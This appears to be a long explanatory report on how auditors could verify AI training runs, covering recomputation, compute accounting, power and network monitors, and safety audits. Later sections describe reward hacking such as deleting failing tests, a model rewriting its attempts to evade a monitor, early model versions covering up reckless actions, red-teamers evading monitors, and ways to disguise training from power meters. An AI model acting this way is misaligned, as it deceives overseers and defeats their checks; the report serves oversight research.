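Suppose a fraction f of the stretches in a transcript is false, and the auditor recomputes n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the stretches are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of checking at least one false stretch. If 0.1% are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. In general, if a fraction f of the stretches is false, the auditor needs about 3/f checks.

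The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, which helps with large runs, but the amount of checking depends heavily on the length of each stretch. The run in the opening example had 500,000 pretraining steps and 500 checkpoints, so each stretch between checkpoints is 1,000 steps long. With only 500 stretches to choose from, checking about 225 different ones is enough to find a 1% falsehood with 95% probability, but that is still 45% of the run.

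Checking single steps would take far less computation. Recomputing 300 of the 500,000 steps takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 12 and a half hours on 1,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 operations per second. But the auditor would need the weights from immediately before each of those steps. Saving the weights for every step would fill 500,000 terabytes, and more in practice, since restarting a run exactly also requires the optimiser's state, the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer instead repeat a chosen stretch on its own machines, saving checkpoints at closer intervals. The auditor then picks a smaller piece to examine, and the process continues until the piece is small enough for the auditor to recompute.

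The formula assumes that the developer can't predict which stretches the auditor will choose, and that recomputing a false stretch always exposes it. If recomputing exposes a false stretch only half the time, the auditor needs twice as many checks. Someone also has to read the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a developer could declare code that behaves in non-standard ways, and that recomputing would then reproduce the declared result without confirming that any normal training took place.

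Sampling is likely to catch large falsifications but can easily miss small ones. If the developer has falsified one step of a 500,000-step run, the auditor must recompute 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding it. This hardly matters for many rules, because a single step adds little capability, but it does matter for sabotage. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

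### Why the same work gives different numbers

Computers round after nearly every operation on fractions, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, it first gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00. Adding the last number gives 1.004 again, so the final answer is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

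An AI chip splits each long sum among thousands of small processors, and different kinds of chip split it differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) also describes differences in memory speed, which change the order in which numbers arrive. The resulting discrepancies begin in the last digits, but they grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced.

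One response is to accept a small mismatch. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the slopes from which each update is calculated, and allows differences up to a limit set by experiment. *SciCheck* (2026) recomputes a few steps at a time from a starting state and data that the developer has committed to. For a whole run, it checks only whether the record looks like one that genuine training would produce, because different random starts lead to different but equally valid models. Any tolerance for honest noise also leaves room for dishonest changes.

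The alternative is to remove the noise. Srivastava and colleagues have the developer and the auditor calculate with more digits than they need and then round. Their results can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the developer records which way it rounded where this could happen, and the auditor rounds the same way. The researchers obtained identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for models of 23 million and 117 million weights. Exact agreement makes disputes easy to settle, because the two sides can compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the half where the disagreement began, and so on. With a hash for each of 500,000 steps, they would find the first disputed step in about 19 comparisons. However, the auditor has to repeat the whole run first.

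*Verde* (2025) instead rewrites the basic operations so that every chip adds in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn used this software to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on an ordinary graphics card, a laptop or several other kinds of machine, and get the same result down to the last bit. No single auditor could afford to replay them all, so the plan is for many people to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. This would catch even a single false step, which one auditor checking a sample could miss.

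On the same 48 chips, ordinary software ran about five times as fast as the exact version, and recording a hash at every step slowed the exact version further. Training took 27.8 days. It would have taken about four at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for the ordinary software. If the run in the opening example slowed down fivefold, it would take 300 days instead of 60, and the bill for its 15,000 chips would rise from about $43 million to $216 million. Few commercial developers would volunteer for that, although Donaghy and colleagues expect to greatly reduce the computing overhead of hashing.

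*Hawkeye* (2026) leaves the extra work to the auditor. The developer trains at full speed with its usual software, and the auditor reproduces the training chip's exact rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the results matched the chip's every time. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training, but a complete replay would also have to reproduce the sums that chips exchange. This still looks like the more promising approach for very large runs, because the developer gives up almost nothing.

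### Hardware guarantees and mathematical proofs

Confidential computing could reduce the need for recomputation. The chip encrypts code and data so that the machine's owner cannot read them, and issues an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. If the auditor has approved the training code, and that code hashes the data it reads, the attestation is evidence of what the chip did.

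The measured overhead of confidential computing varies widely. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four chips took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent each other. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured an overhead of only 10 to 13% on eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. The models and software also differed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the hardware.

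Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They tested a single machine, whereas a large run needs thousands, and they didn't measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between machines. They also assumed the technology was secure. *OVIG* calls hardware attestation important but incomplete, citing recent work on risks from the chip's internal design and from the host computer. Srivastava and colleagues add that clients lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. A developer under audit may have the chips in its own building, which is a harder case than the cloud use that vendors designed the technology for.

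A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that a computation was correct, which the auditor can check without trusting a chip or seeing the data or weights used. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model because training is long, often involves randomness, and carries its state from one step to the next. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives the figures below for VeriML and zkDL, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give those for Kaizen and their own system in *zkLLMPoT*.

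| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time to make the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriML | Training with batches of 128 images | Small image classifier | 16.7 seconds, against 1.5 for the computation itself |
| zkDL | One training update on 64 examples | 10 million weights | Under a second |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on the auditor's text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
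| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 500,000 steps one after another would take more than 14 years, even for a network far smaller than the one in the example. zkLLMPoT is fast because it proves a model's test score rather than its training. Its times cover the main operations on passages of 512 tokens, not a complete proof. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test text, and the developer proves what the model scored on it. This could be valuable for evaluations, since the developer couldn't substitute a different model or tune the weights to the test. But the model could have reached that score through any training, so the proof doesn't establish where the weights came from.

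### What a perfect match leaves unknown

Even if these difficulties were solved, recomputation could confirm that a run matched its declaration without showing that the run was safe. Every step could match even if the developer had truthfully declared that it trained on thousands of virology papers, that its grader rewarded the model for deleting tests its code had failed, and that it resumed training the morning after an alarming safety result.

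Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge something similar about Open-1B: replaying its training doesn't remove its biases. They say an auditor can be certain which biases may be present, but this is slightly overstated. The auditor can be certain which documents went in, but can't tell from recomputation what the model learned from those 400 billion tokens. The auditor also can't use recomputation to judge whether the developer was right to resume after the alarming result. That requires knowing what the test measured, who made the decision, and what standard they should have followed.

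## Checking for training that was not declared

An auditor who has recomputed a declared run still doesn't know what the developer's other chips were doing. They may have been serving customers, or training a second model on the virology papers that the developer left out of the declared run. To rule out undeclared training, the auditor has to account for every hour of every chip, including any that the developer hasn't mentioned.

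Completeness is harder to check than accuracy because an auditor can't sample what the developer left out. If 1% of a transcript is false, recomputing 300 segments of it will probably reveal that. But an auditor can check every job on a list and never learn that one is missing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that an auditor checking for undeclared work has to account for all use of known data centres and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development depends on this kind of check, even those that never mention compute. For example, a company might promise to wait three months before its own staff use a new model, but if it has chips that nobody is monitoring, it could break that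 promise undetected by running the model on them.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting starts with all the time that an operator's chips had available and subtracts whatever the auditor can explain:

unexplained chip-days = chips × days − declared work − idle time

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 9 million chip-days, and the developer's books look like this:

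| Use | Chip-days |
| --- | --- |
| One declared training run (15,000 chips for 60 days) | 900,000 |
| Serving customers | 5,400,000 |
| Experiments | 1,800,000 |
| Idle or broken | 600,000 |
| Unexplained | 300,000 |

The unexplained part is only 3.3% of the total, but at 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, it is enough for a run of about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

A dishonest developer would make its records appear to account for all chip time. It could understate the number of chips, report busy chips as idle, or label a training run as serving customers. It could also overstate how long a real job took. The larger example run from earlier sections was declared as using 30,000 chips at 40% utilisation for about 46 days. If utilisation was actually 50%, the run took only 37 days, and the developer had nine days left, enough for another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the same speed.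 The declared run would still pass every recomputation check, because the developer did carry it out.

To catch undeclared training, the auditor needs to know how fast the declared job could have run. Timing the code on similar chips helps, but the developer may have supplied a slower version than the one it used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the best achievable utilisation and expected power draw, given a workload and a description of the cluster, as an open research problem.

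### Evidence from outside the developer's logs

The developer writes most of the entries in these accounts, so the auditor needs outside evidence to check them. Bills from compute providers are the easiest to get, but the auditor has to collect them from every provider and also count the chips that the developer owns. Lifland points out that a company could also use another company's publicly available model for research, and that work would not appear in its own chip-hours.

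A chip register would help inspectors check the number of chips. It would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory onwards, and inspectors would visit data centres to verify these records. If 6% of registered chips were not at their recorded locations, checking 50 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. However, the register would not help inspectors find chips that were never recorded. A secret site with 6,000 chips would need about 9 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling, and a load of that size would not stand out in an industrial district.

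Network traffic can reveal a training job that is missing from the logs. Chips training a model together must repeatedly exchange updates to its weights, and one full set of updates can be as large as a checkpoint. A device on the network cables can record this exchange, though training methods that exchange updates less often would make the traffic less conspicuous.

Employees may also report a secret run. In a hypothetical case where each employee who knows about the run has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, if 50 know, and under 10% if only five know. An auditor should therefore consider how many people would have to know about a secret run.

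*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups these methods into six layers, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. It covers states checking on each other, and jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Most detailed view of what the chip did | Hard to secure if one side distrusts the supplier; old chips may need replacing |
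| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | Can go onto existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices give the expected total, and trusted machines check that the declared work adds up to it | Can go onto existing chips | Probably needs a separate trusted cluster as well as new sensors |
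| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | One country may be able to do it alone | Adversarial, and other countries can't easily check the findings |

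The main argument for using several layers is that they fail for different reasons. If a developer finds a way to fool a power meter, a disgruntled engineer could still report it. The paper concludes that a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself. That seems optimistic for the three layers that rely on people, because the paper rates their effectiveness as unclear. According to the paper, operators will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

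### What a power meter can detect

Power is an attractive signal because every operation uses energy and the auditor can own the meter. Chips also report their own power use, but *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) explains that the software reading the chips' power counters is under the operator's control. An operator could invent the readings, or replay old ones from an authorised job while a hidden job runs.

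The simplest use of a meter is to compare total energy with declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation this would miss. The energy recorded over a period is

E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0

where C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy that each kind of operation uses, and E_0 is overhead such as cooling. The auditor sees only E. The operator can change the energy per operation through the number format, the values being multiplied, and the chip's voltage. It can therefore do the declared work cheaply, let the auditor assume that the work was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work.

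Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. If overhead is known exactly, the most that can go unnoticed, as a share of the machine's capacity, is the smaller of two amounts:

h × (r_max − r_min) / r_h and γ × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up, r_max and r_min are the most and least energy that a declared operation might use, and γ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs. Suppose declared work takes up half the capacity and uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses 0.5 units per operation and runs twice as fast. The energy limit is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the time limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The energy limit is lower, so the operator could hide work equal to 40% of the machine's capacity.

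Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on NVIDIA A100 chips and got a worst case of 1.16. This means the meter can't rule out hidden operations totaling 1.16 times what the machine could perform in the whole period at the declared format's top speed. The ratio can exceed 1 if the hidden work uses the faster 8-bit format. The worst case may combine conditions that no real schedule could achieve together, but a schedule designed to match the energy of honest work still hid at least 0.41 on the same scale.

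Extra restrictions, including a right for the auditor to re-run the declared work under the observed operating conditions, lowered the limit to 0.059. That is still a lot of computation for a large operator. Capacity here means peak speed, so for 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 FLOP per second, 5.9% over 90 days is 4.6 × 10^25 operations. The calculation also assumes a perfect meter and that the declared work really took place. Total energy is therefore useful for little more than catching crude lies, such as a developer calling a hall full of busy chips idle.

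The pattern of power use is more revealing than the total. In most large training runs, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular beat. Serving customers has no such beat, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, also from 2026 and by the same three researchers, uses an algorithm from sonar that follows a tone as it drifts. It needs only two meter readings a second. On five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

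They also tried eight ways of hiding training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the algorithm. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

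The results are encouraging, but all the recordings came from a simulation, which included a model of customer traffic that Kimpson and colleagues built themselves. The method also can't tell whether training caused the repeating pattern it detects, so other jobs with a similar pattern cause false alarms.

### A current probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded its current ten million times a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 other kinds of work, and trained a classifier to separate training, serving and everything else. It was right 97% of the time on models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights, because that step moves a lot of data but involves little arithmetic.

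The four disguises tested worked less well against this classifier than one might expect, and all of them slowed training, by 28% to 69%. The most successful one trained only a small add-on to the model and hid each update among ordinary answers to prompts. A classifier trained on the other three disguises detected this one 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks specifically for the dip raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

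A classifier like this has to learn what training looks like, so it may miss training that an operator has disguised in a way the auditor didn't anticipate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes the opposite approach, in which the auditor records only the permitted work and the monitor flags anything that doesn't resemble it.

The study used one H200 with a similar probe and a small language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson recorded the current for a total of 23.4 hours over several days. Reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle were permitted, but training was prohibited, whether done openly or hidden in one of five ways, such as alternating it with customer requests or running both at once. The monitor scored each five-second window by how much it differed from permitted activity, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive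 windows scored too high.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training under all five disguises. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, among ordinary requests. The monitor caught all of them, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, although the chip was serving requests for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest.

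One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. But if 100,000 chips each had a probe and gave false alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could monitor a random sample of chips, or respond only when many alarms go off together, as would happen if a hidden run used thousands of chips. Nobody has tested either approach. An alarm also doesn't prove that a chip is being used for training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI.

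The recordings of permitted work are the scheme's weak point, because the auditor has to make them on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, a failure the auditor would notice. Mistakes in setting the alarm threshold can be much harder to spot. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold made one kind of hidden training undetectable, and no alarms on permitted work revealed the problem. An operator who secretly runs a minute and a half of training while the auditor records could therefore hide that kind of training from the monitor.

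Kimpson recommends watching closely while making the recordings, spreading them over several days, and testing the monitor with known training that looks as much as possible like permitted work. Openly run training isn't a sufficient test, because the blinded monitor still flagged nearly all of it. The study leaves out the add-on disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp, and its operator never adapted to the monitor. A company that serves dozens of models would have much more permitted work to record, and a real run spans thousands of chips.

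### Sealed records of network traffic

Power measurements can suggest that something undeclared happened, but they can't identify it. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a system that could. It is a working draft, published to attract criticism, and it assumes the hardest case: two hostile states with the best hackers in the world, each of which expects the other to cheat and to steal secrets. It would work roughly as follows:

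1. Simple devices sit on the network cables inside the data centre and hash everything that passes. They have fixed functions, so there is no software to hack.
2. The inspecting side receives only the signed hashes. The operator keeps the actual data.
3. The operator supplies a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as the answer to a particular request. Nobody has to trust this list.
4. The inspecting side picks stretches at random. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed cluster, which checks it against the hashes and recomputes the work.
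5. The cluster releases only an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand.

Unlike recomputing a declared run, hashing covers all the traffic on the monitored cables, so the operator can't leave out a job it wants to hide. It can still try to hide work on chips whose traffic doesn't cross those cables, or to smuggle results out inside data that looks harmless. Cankaya therefore adds compute accounting, memory wiping, physical guards and sensors that detect radio or sound signals. The two sides don't have to trust the same chip, because each relies on hardware from its own suppliers and the two sets of results have to match.

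Cankaya aims to deter cheating, which doesn't require perfect security. An operator that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection every time, and cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. The deterrent is weaker if an operator can blame a failed check on a faulty component. Faults really will cause some failed checks, so the two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate them. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be deployable in weeks or months.

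Nothing like this is in use. Perrigo's TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) describes the field as a small group of engineers. Amodo, one of the organisations involved, hosts the H200 that both current-probe studies used and makes it available to outside researchers. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the field is now developing pilot systems to let an operator prove claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference and not training" (inference means running a finished model).

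Opinions about whether verification tools are ready differ less than they seem to. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, found that many international agreements look verifiable without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, says the technical tools aren't ready to deploy today. If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools let them switch the data centres back on.

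### Publishing how a company divides its compute

A company willing to cooperate could start with something much simpler. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish what share of their compute goes to each purpose, and that an outside auditor check the figures. The plan has four steps.

The company first logs every job in a database, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also includes the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs it started. For a job that runs a model, the log includes the model's name, the number of tokens and, where the company is allowed to keep it, the transcript. It also records whether the output is later used in training.

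The company then converts all the chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using both AI and people. The central category, capabilities research, covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define this precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't get large capability improvements from compute it has labelled as something else. In their example disclosure, capabilities research uses 64% of compute and serving customers uses 21%, including 2% whose output goes back into training. Safeguards and other research use 4% each, and the remaining 7% is idle.

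The third step is publication, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure would include the method, the unresolved discrepancies, an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 projects labelled as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute were mislabelled, there would be a 96% chance that the sample of 30 included at least one mislabelled project. If 1% were, the chance would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

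The disclosure would also give the rates used to convert between types of chip, which can matter as much as the logs. Suppose a company has 50,000 older chips used to serve customers and 50,000 newer ones, each 2.5 times as powerful, used for research. Research then takes 71% of its compute. If the company counts each newer chip as only twice as powerful as an older one, it can report 67% without falsifying any logs.

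In the last step, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even with those incentives. That figure is their own estimate, not the result of a trial, and a first attempt could easily do worse.

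If the 6% applies to all of a company's compute, then for the developer with 100,000 chips it amounts to 540,000 of the 9 million chip-days, the equivalent of 6,000 chips running for the whole 90 days. The hidden run could be as large as

540,000 × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly twice the EU's threshold, though well below California's 10^26. A developer with a million chips could hide ten times as much, 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and exceed both thresholds. So an audit with a 6% error would be good evidence about where most of a company's compute went, and could support a rule that caps the share spent on research. It could not rule out another large training run.

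How much uncertainty to accept is partly a political question. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the negotiations in early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from a technical expert. They never agreed, and the treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests. With AI training, a government that would tolerate a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP but not one of 10^26 could accept a 6% error from a company with 100,000 chips, but would need a much smaller one from a company with a million.

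### Serving only, or permitted training

Most of these methods work better when the list of permitted work is short. Many researchers therefore want to begin with the simplest possible rule, that the monitored chips may run approved models and do nothing else. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) calls checking this rule "inference-only verification". The alternative is "training verification", which checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers training verification arguably more technically demanding, but it would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into the inference-only approach, but doesn't oppose work on it.

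Inference-only verification is attractive because any training is a violation, so the auditor never has to decide whether a particular training run is acceptable. Answering a prompt is also a short job that an auditor can repeat with little compute. Lui notes that *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later.

Other researchers would build the restriction into the hardware. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a plan from October 2026 to stop, for perhaps ten years, making chips that can train frontier models. Manufacturers would instead make chips that run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. This would simplify audits of new data centres, but the chips already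 installed could still be used for training.

A check done purely in software would be the cheapest. *notes on software based compute usage verification* asks whether a chip's owner could use cryptography to prove that the chip did very little besides an allowed computation. Its author doubts that the problem is worth solving, since there may be simpler ways to reach the same goal.

Inference-only verification would have to be very strict to stop a determined developer. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory often enough to erase a half-trained model, and recomputing outputs so thoroughly that almost no data can leave the data centre disguised as ordinary output. Either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and developers might need a year or more to work around them. No known prototype is strict enough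 yet.

Another difficulty is that much of modern training consists of running models. In the larger example from earlier sections, generating the reinforcement learning attempts and the synthetic text takes 3.3 × 10^25 of the 1.05 × 10^26 operations in the widest total, or 31%. A monitor that checks only whether a chip is running an approved model would pass all of this work, so the developer would need other chips only for the remaining 69%. Dean and Larsen's question about whether output feeds into training is meant to catch this, but the answer has to come from the company's own log unless someone can trace where the text went.

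If a company is still allowed to train, an auditor can use the two approaches on different chips. The developer with 100,000 chips used 5.4 million of its 9 million chip-days to serve customers. If an inference-only check showed that none of those were used for training, the auditor could concentrate on the other 3.6 million. A 6% error in accounting for the 3.6 million could hide a training run of about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

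## Checking whether a run was conducted safely

A developer can account truthfully for every chip-hour and still train a dangerous model carelessly. To judge whether the run was safe, an auditor has to examine the model as it develops, the training process, and the company's decisions during the run. Examining only one of these can mislead the auditor, because a carelessly trained model may pass its tests by luck, and an executive may ignore a worrying result that careful engineers report.

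### Testing checkpoints

The developer in the opening example says it halted the run twice for safety tests. Such halts constrain the developer only if it has agreed beforehand on the stopping points, the tests, the scores that would keep the run halted, and who may restart it. Otherwise it can look at a bad score and decide it is acceptable.

The stopping points can't be too far apart, because a model's abilities can grow a lot between them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small group of customers in April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the earlier version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The later version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial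 control system, which no model had done before. Anthropic's partners received the later version, so an auditor who tested only the earlier one would have underestimated the model that people were using.

Ten attempts is a small sample, though. If both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, the later one would still succeed at least three more times than the earlier one in about 13% of such comparisons. Small samples also make stopping rules less reliable. If the rule is to halt when the model succeeds in at least 5 of 10 attempts, a model that truly succeeds half the time would avoid a halt 38% of the time. With 40 attempts and a halt at 14 successes, it would avoid a halt only about 2% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 25% would trigger a needless halt about 10% of the time under that rule. At 100 million tokens each, 40 attempts would use less than 0.01% of the pretraining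 compute of the larger example run.

A model can also fail a dangerous task because it refuses to try, and someone who steals the model or a later round of training could remove the refusals. The auditor should therefore also test a version trained to refuse less. Anthropic tested such a version of Mythos Preview on its ability to carry out a secret side task and found no increase in success.

### Training data, rewards and environments

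A reinforcement learning environment consists of a task, its tools and its grader. The main thing to look for in an environment is reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing the task, for instance by deleting the tests that its code fails.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, describes how the company looks for such faults. Before training, Anthropic screens the environments for opportunities for reward hacking and for graders that reward something other than what the task specifies. It found and fixed many problems this way, but also trained on some faulty environments that the screening missed. It hasn't measured how well the screening works. In a separate screening, Anthropic looked for environments where gaining power or resources would raise the score, and found none that worried it.

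During training, AI monitors read the model's attempts. People couldn't do this alone, because one reader spending a minute on each attempt would need about 83 working years to read 10 million. When Anthropic tested a key part of the monitoring on known reward hacks, it caught about 90% of them often enough to rate the problem as severe. It was unreliable at spotting attempts that did only the part of a task the grader would check. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite some attempts to make them harder to catch. A single rewrite never brought one below the level for a severe rating. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. An auditor with the training code could check whether the models were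 trained that way.

Some faults are programming errors. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning attempts, an error gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning. A grader with this access may reward reasoning that merely looks good, which makes the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An auditor could have looked for it with little effort by listing the inputs to each grader.

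The auditor should also search the training data for the safety tests, since a model that has trained on a test may pass it and behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of part of its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the criticisms Anthropic published included that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data.

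### Weight security and use inside the company

Someone who steals a checkpoint can run the model without any of the developer's monitoring. The run in the opening example produces 500 checkpoints, so the auditor has to ask how the developer protects the old ones as well as the latest. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems and requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. If such a limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 28 hours, which would give the company time to notice. An auditor could test the limit by trying to copy a dummy file of the same size.

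The most serious incidents can happen before release, when the company's own staff start using the model. All the severe incidents Anthropic observed with Mythos Preview involved early versions, which it used extensively and shared with some outside pilot users. The model took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, appeared to cover them up. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally.

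To check how a model was used internally, the auditor examines which systems it could reach, which of its sessions the monitors covered, and how easily a model could evade those monitors. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. The employee's best strategy evaded the main monitor almost every time. Anthropic also planted five transcripts of bad behaviour in a day's traffic, and its filters passed four of them on for human review.

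### Who decided to continue

The auditor also needs to know who saw each test result, who decided to carry on, and who objected. The official account may not match the logs. Suppose the head of safety signed off on the second set of results at 18:00 on a Thursday, but the scheduler log shows that the 15,000 chips resumed training at 13:00 on the Wednesday, 29 hours before that approval.

Researchers at Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI used public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to describe a typical developer. They found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). One named role could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was finished, but no named role was responsible for withdrawing it. Someone inside each company may well hold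 these powers, and an auditor could ask who does and when that person last used them.

### Looking for a fault planted on purpose

If an audit finds nothing wrong, either the model is sound or the audit is weak. Researchers can test the audit by deliberately training a fault into a model and asking investigators to find it. Marks and colleagues published an early exercise of this kind in 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Anthropic summarises it together with later ones:

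| Investigators | Models with a planted fault | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, in the 2025 exercise | A Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to be subtly misaligned | Found the behaviour and its cause |
| An AI auditor working alone | Claude Sonnet 3.5 models instructed to behave oddly | Succeeded 7 times out of 10 |
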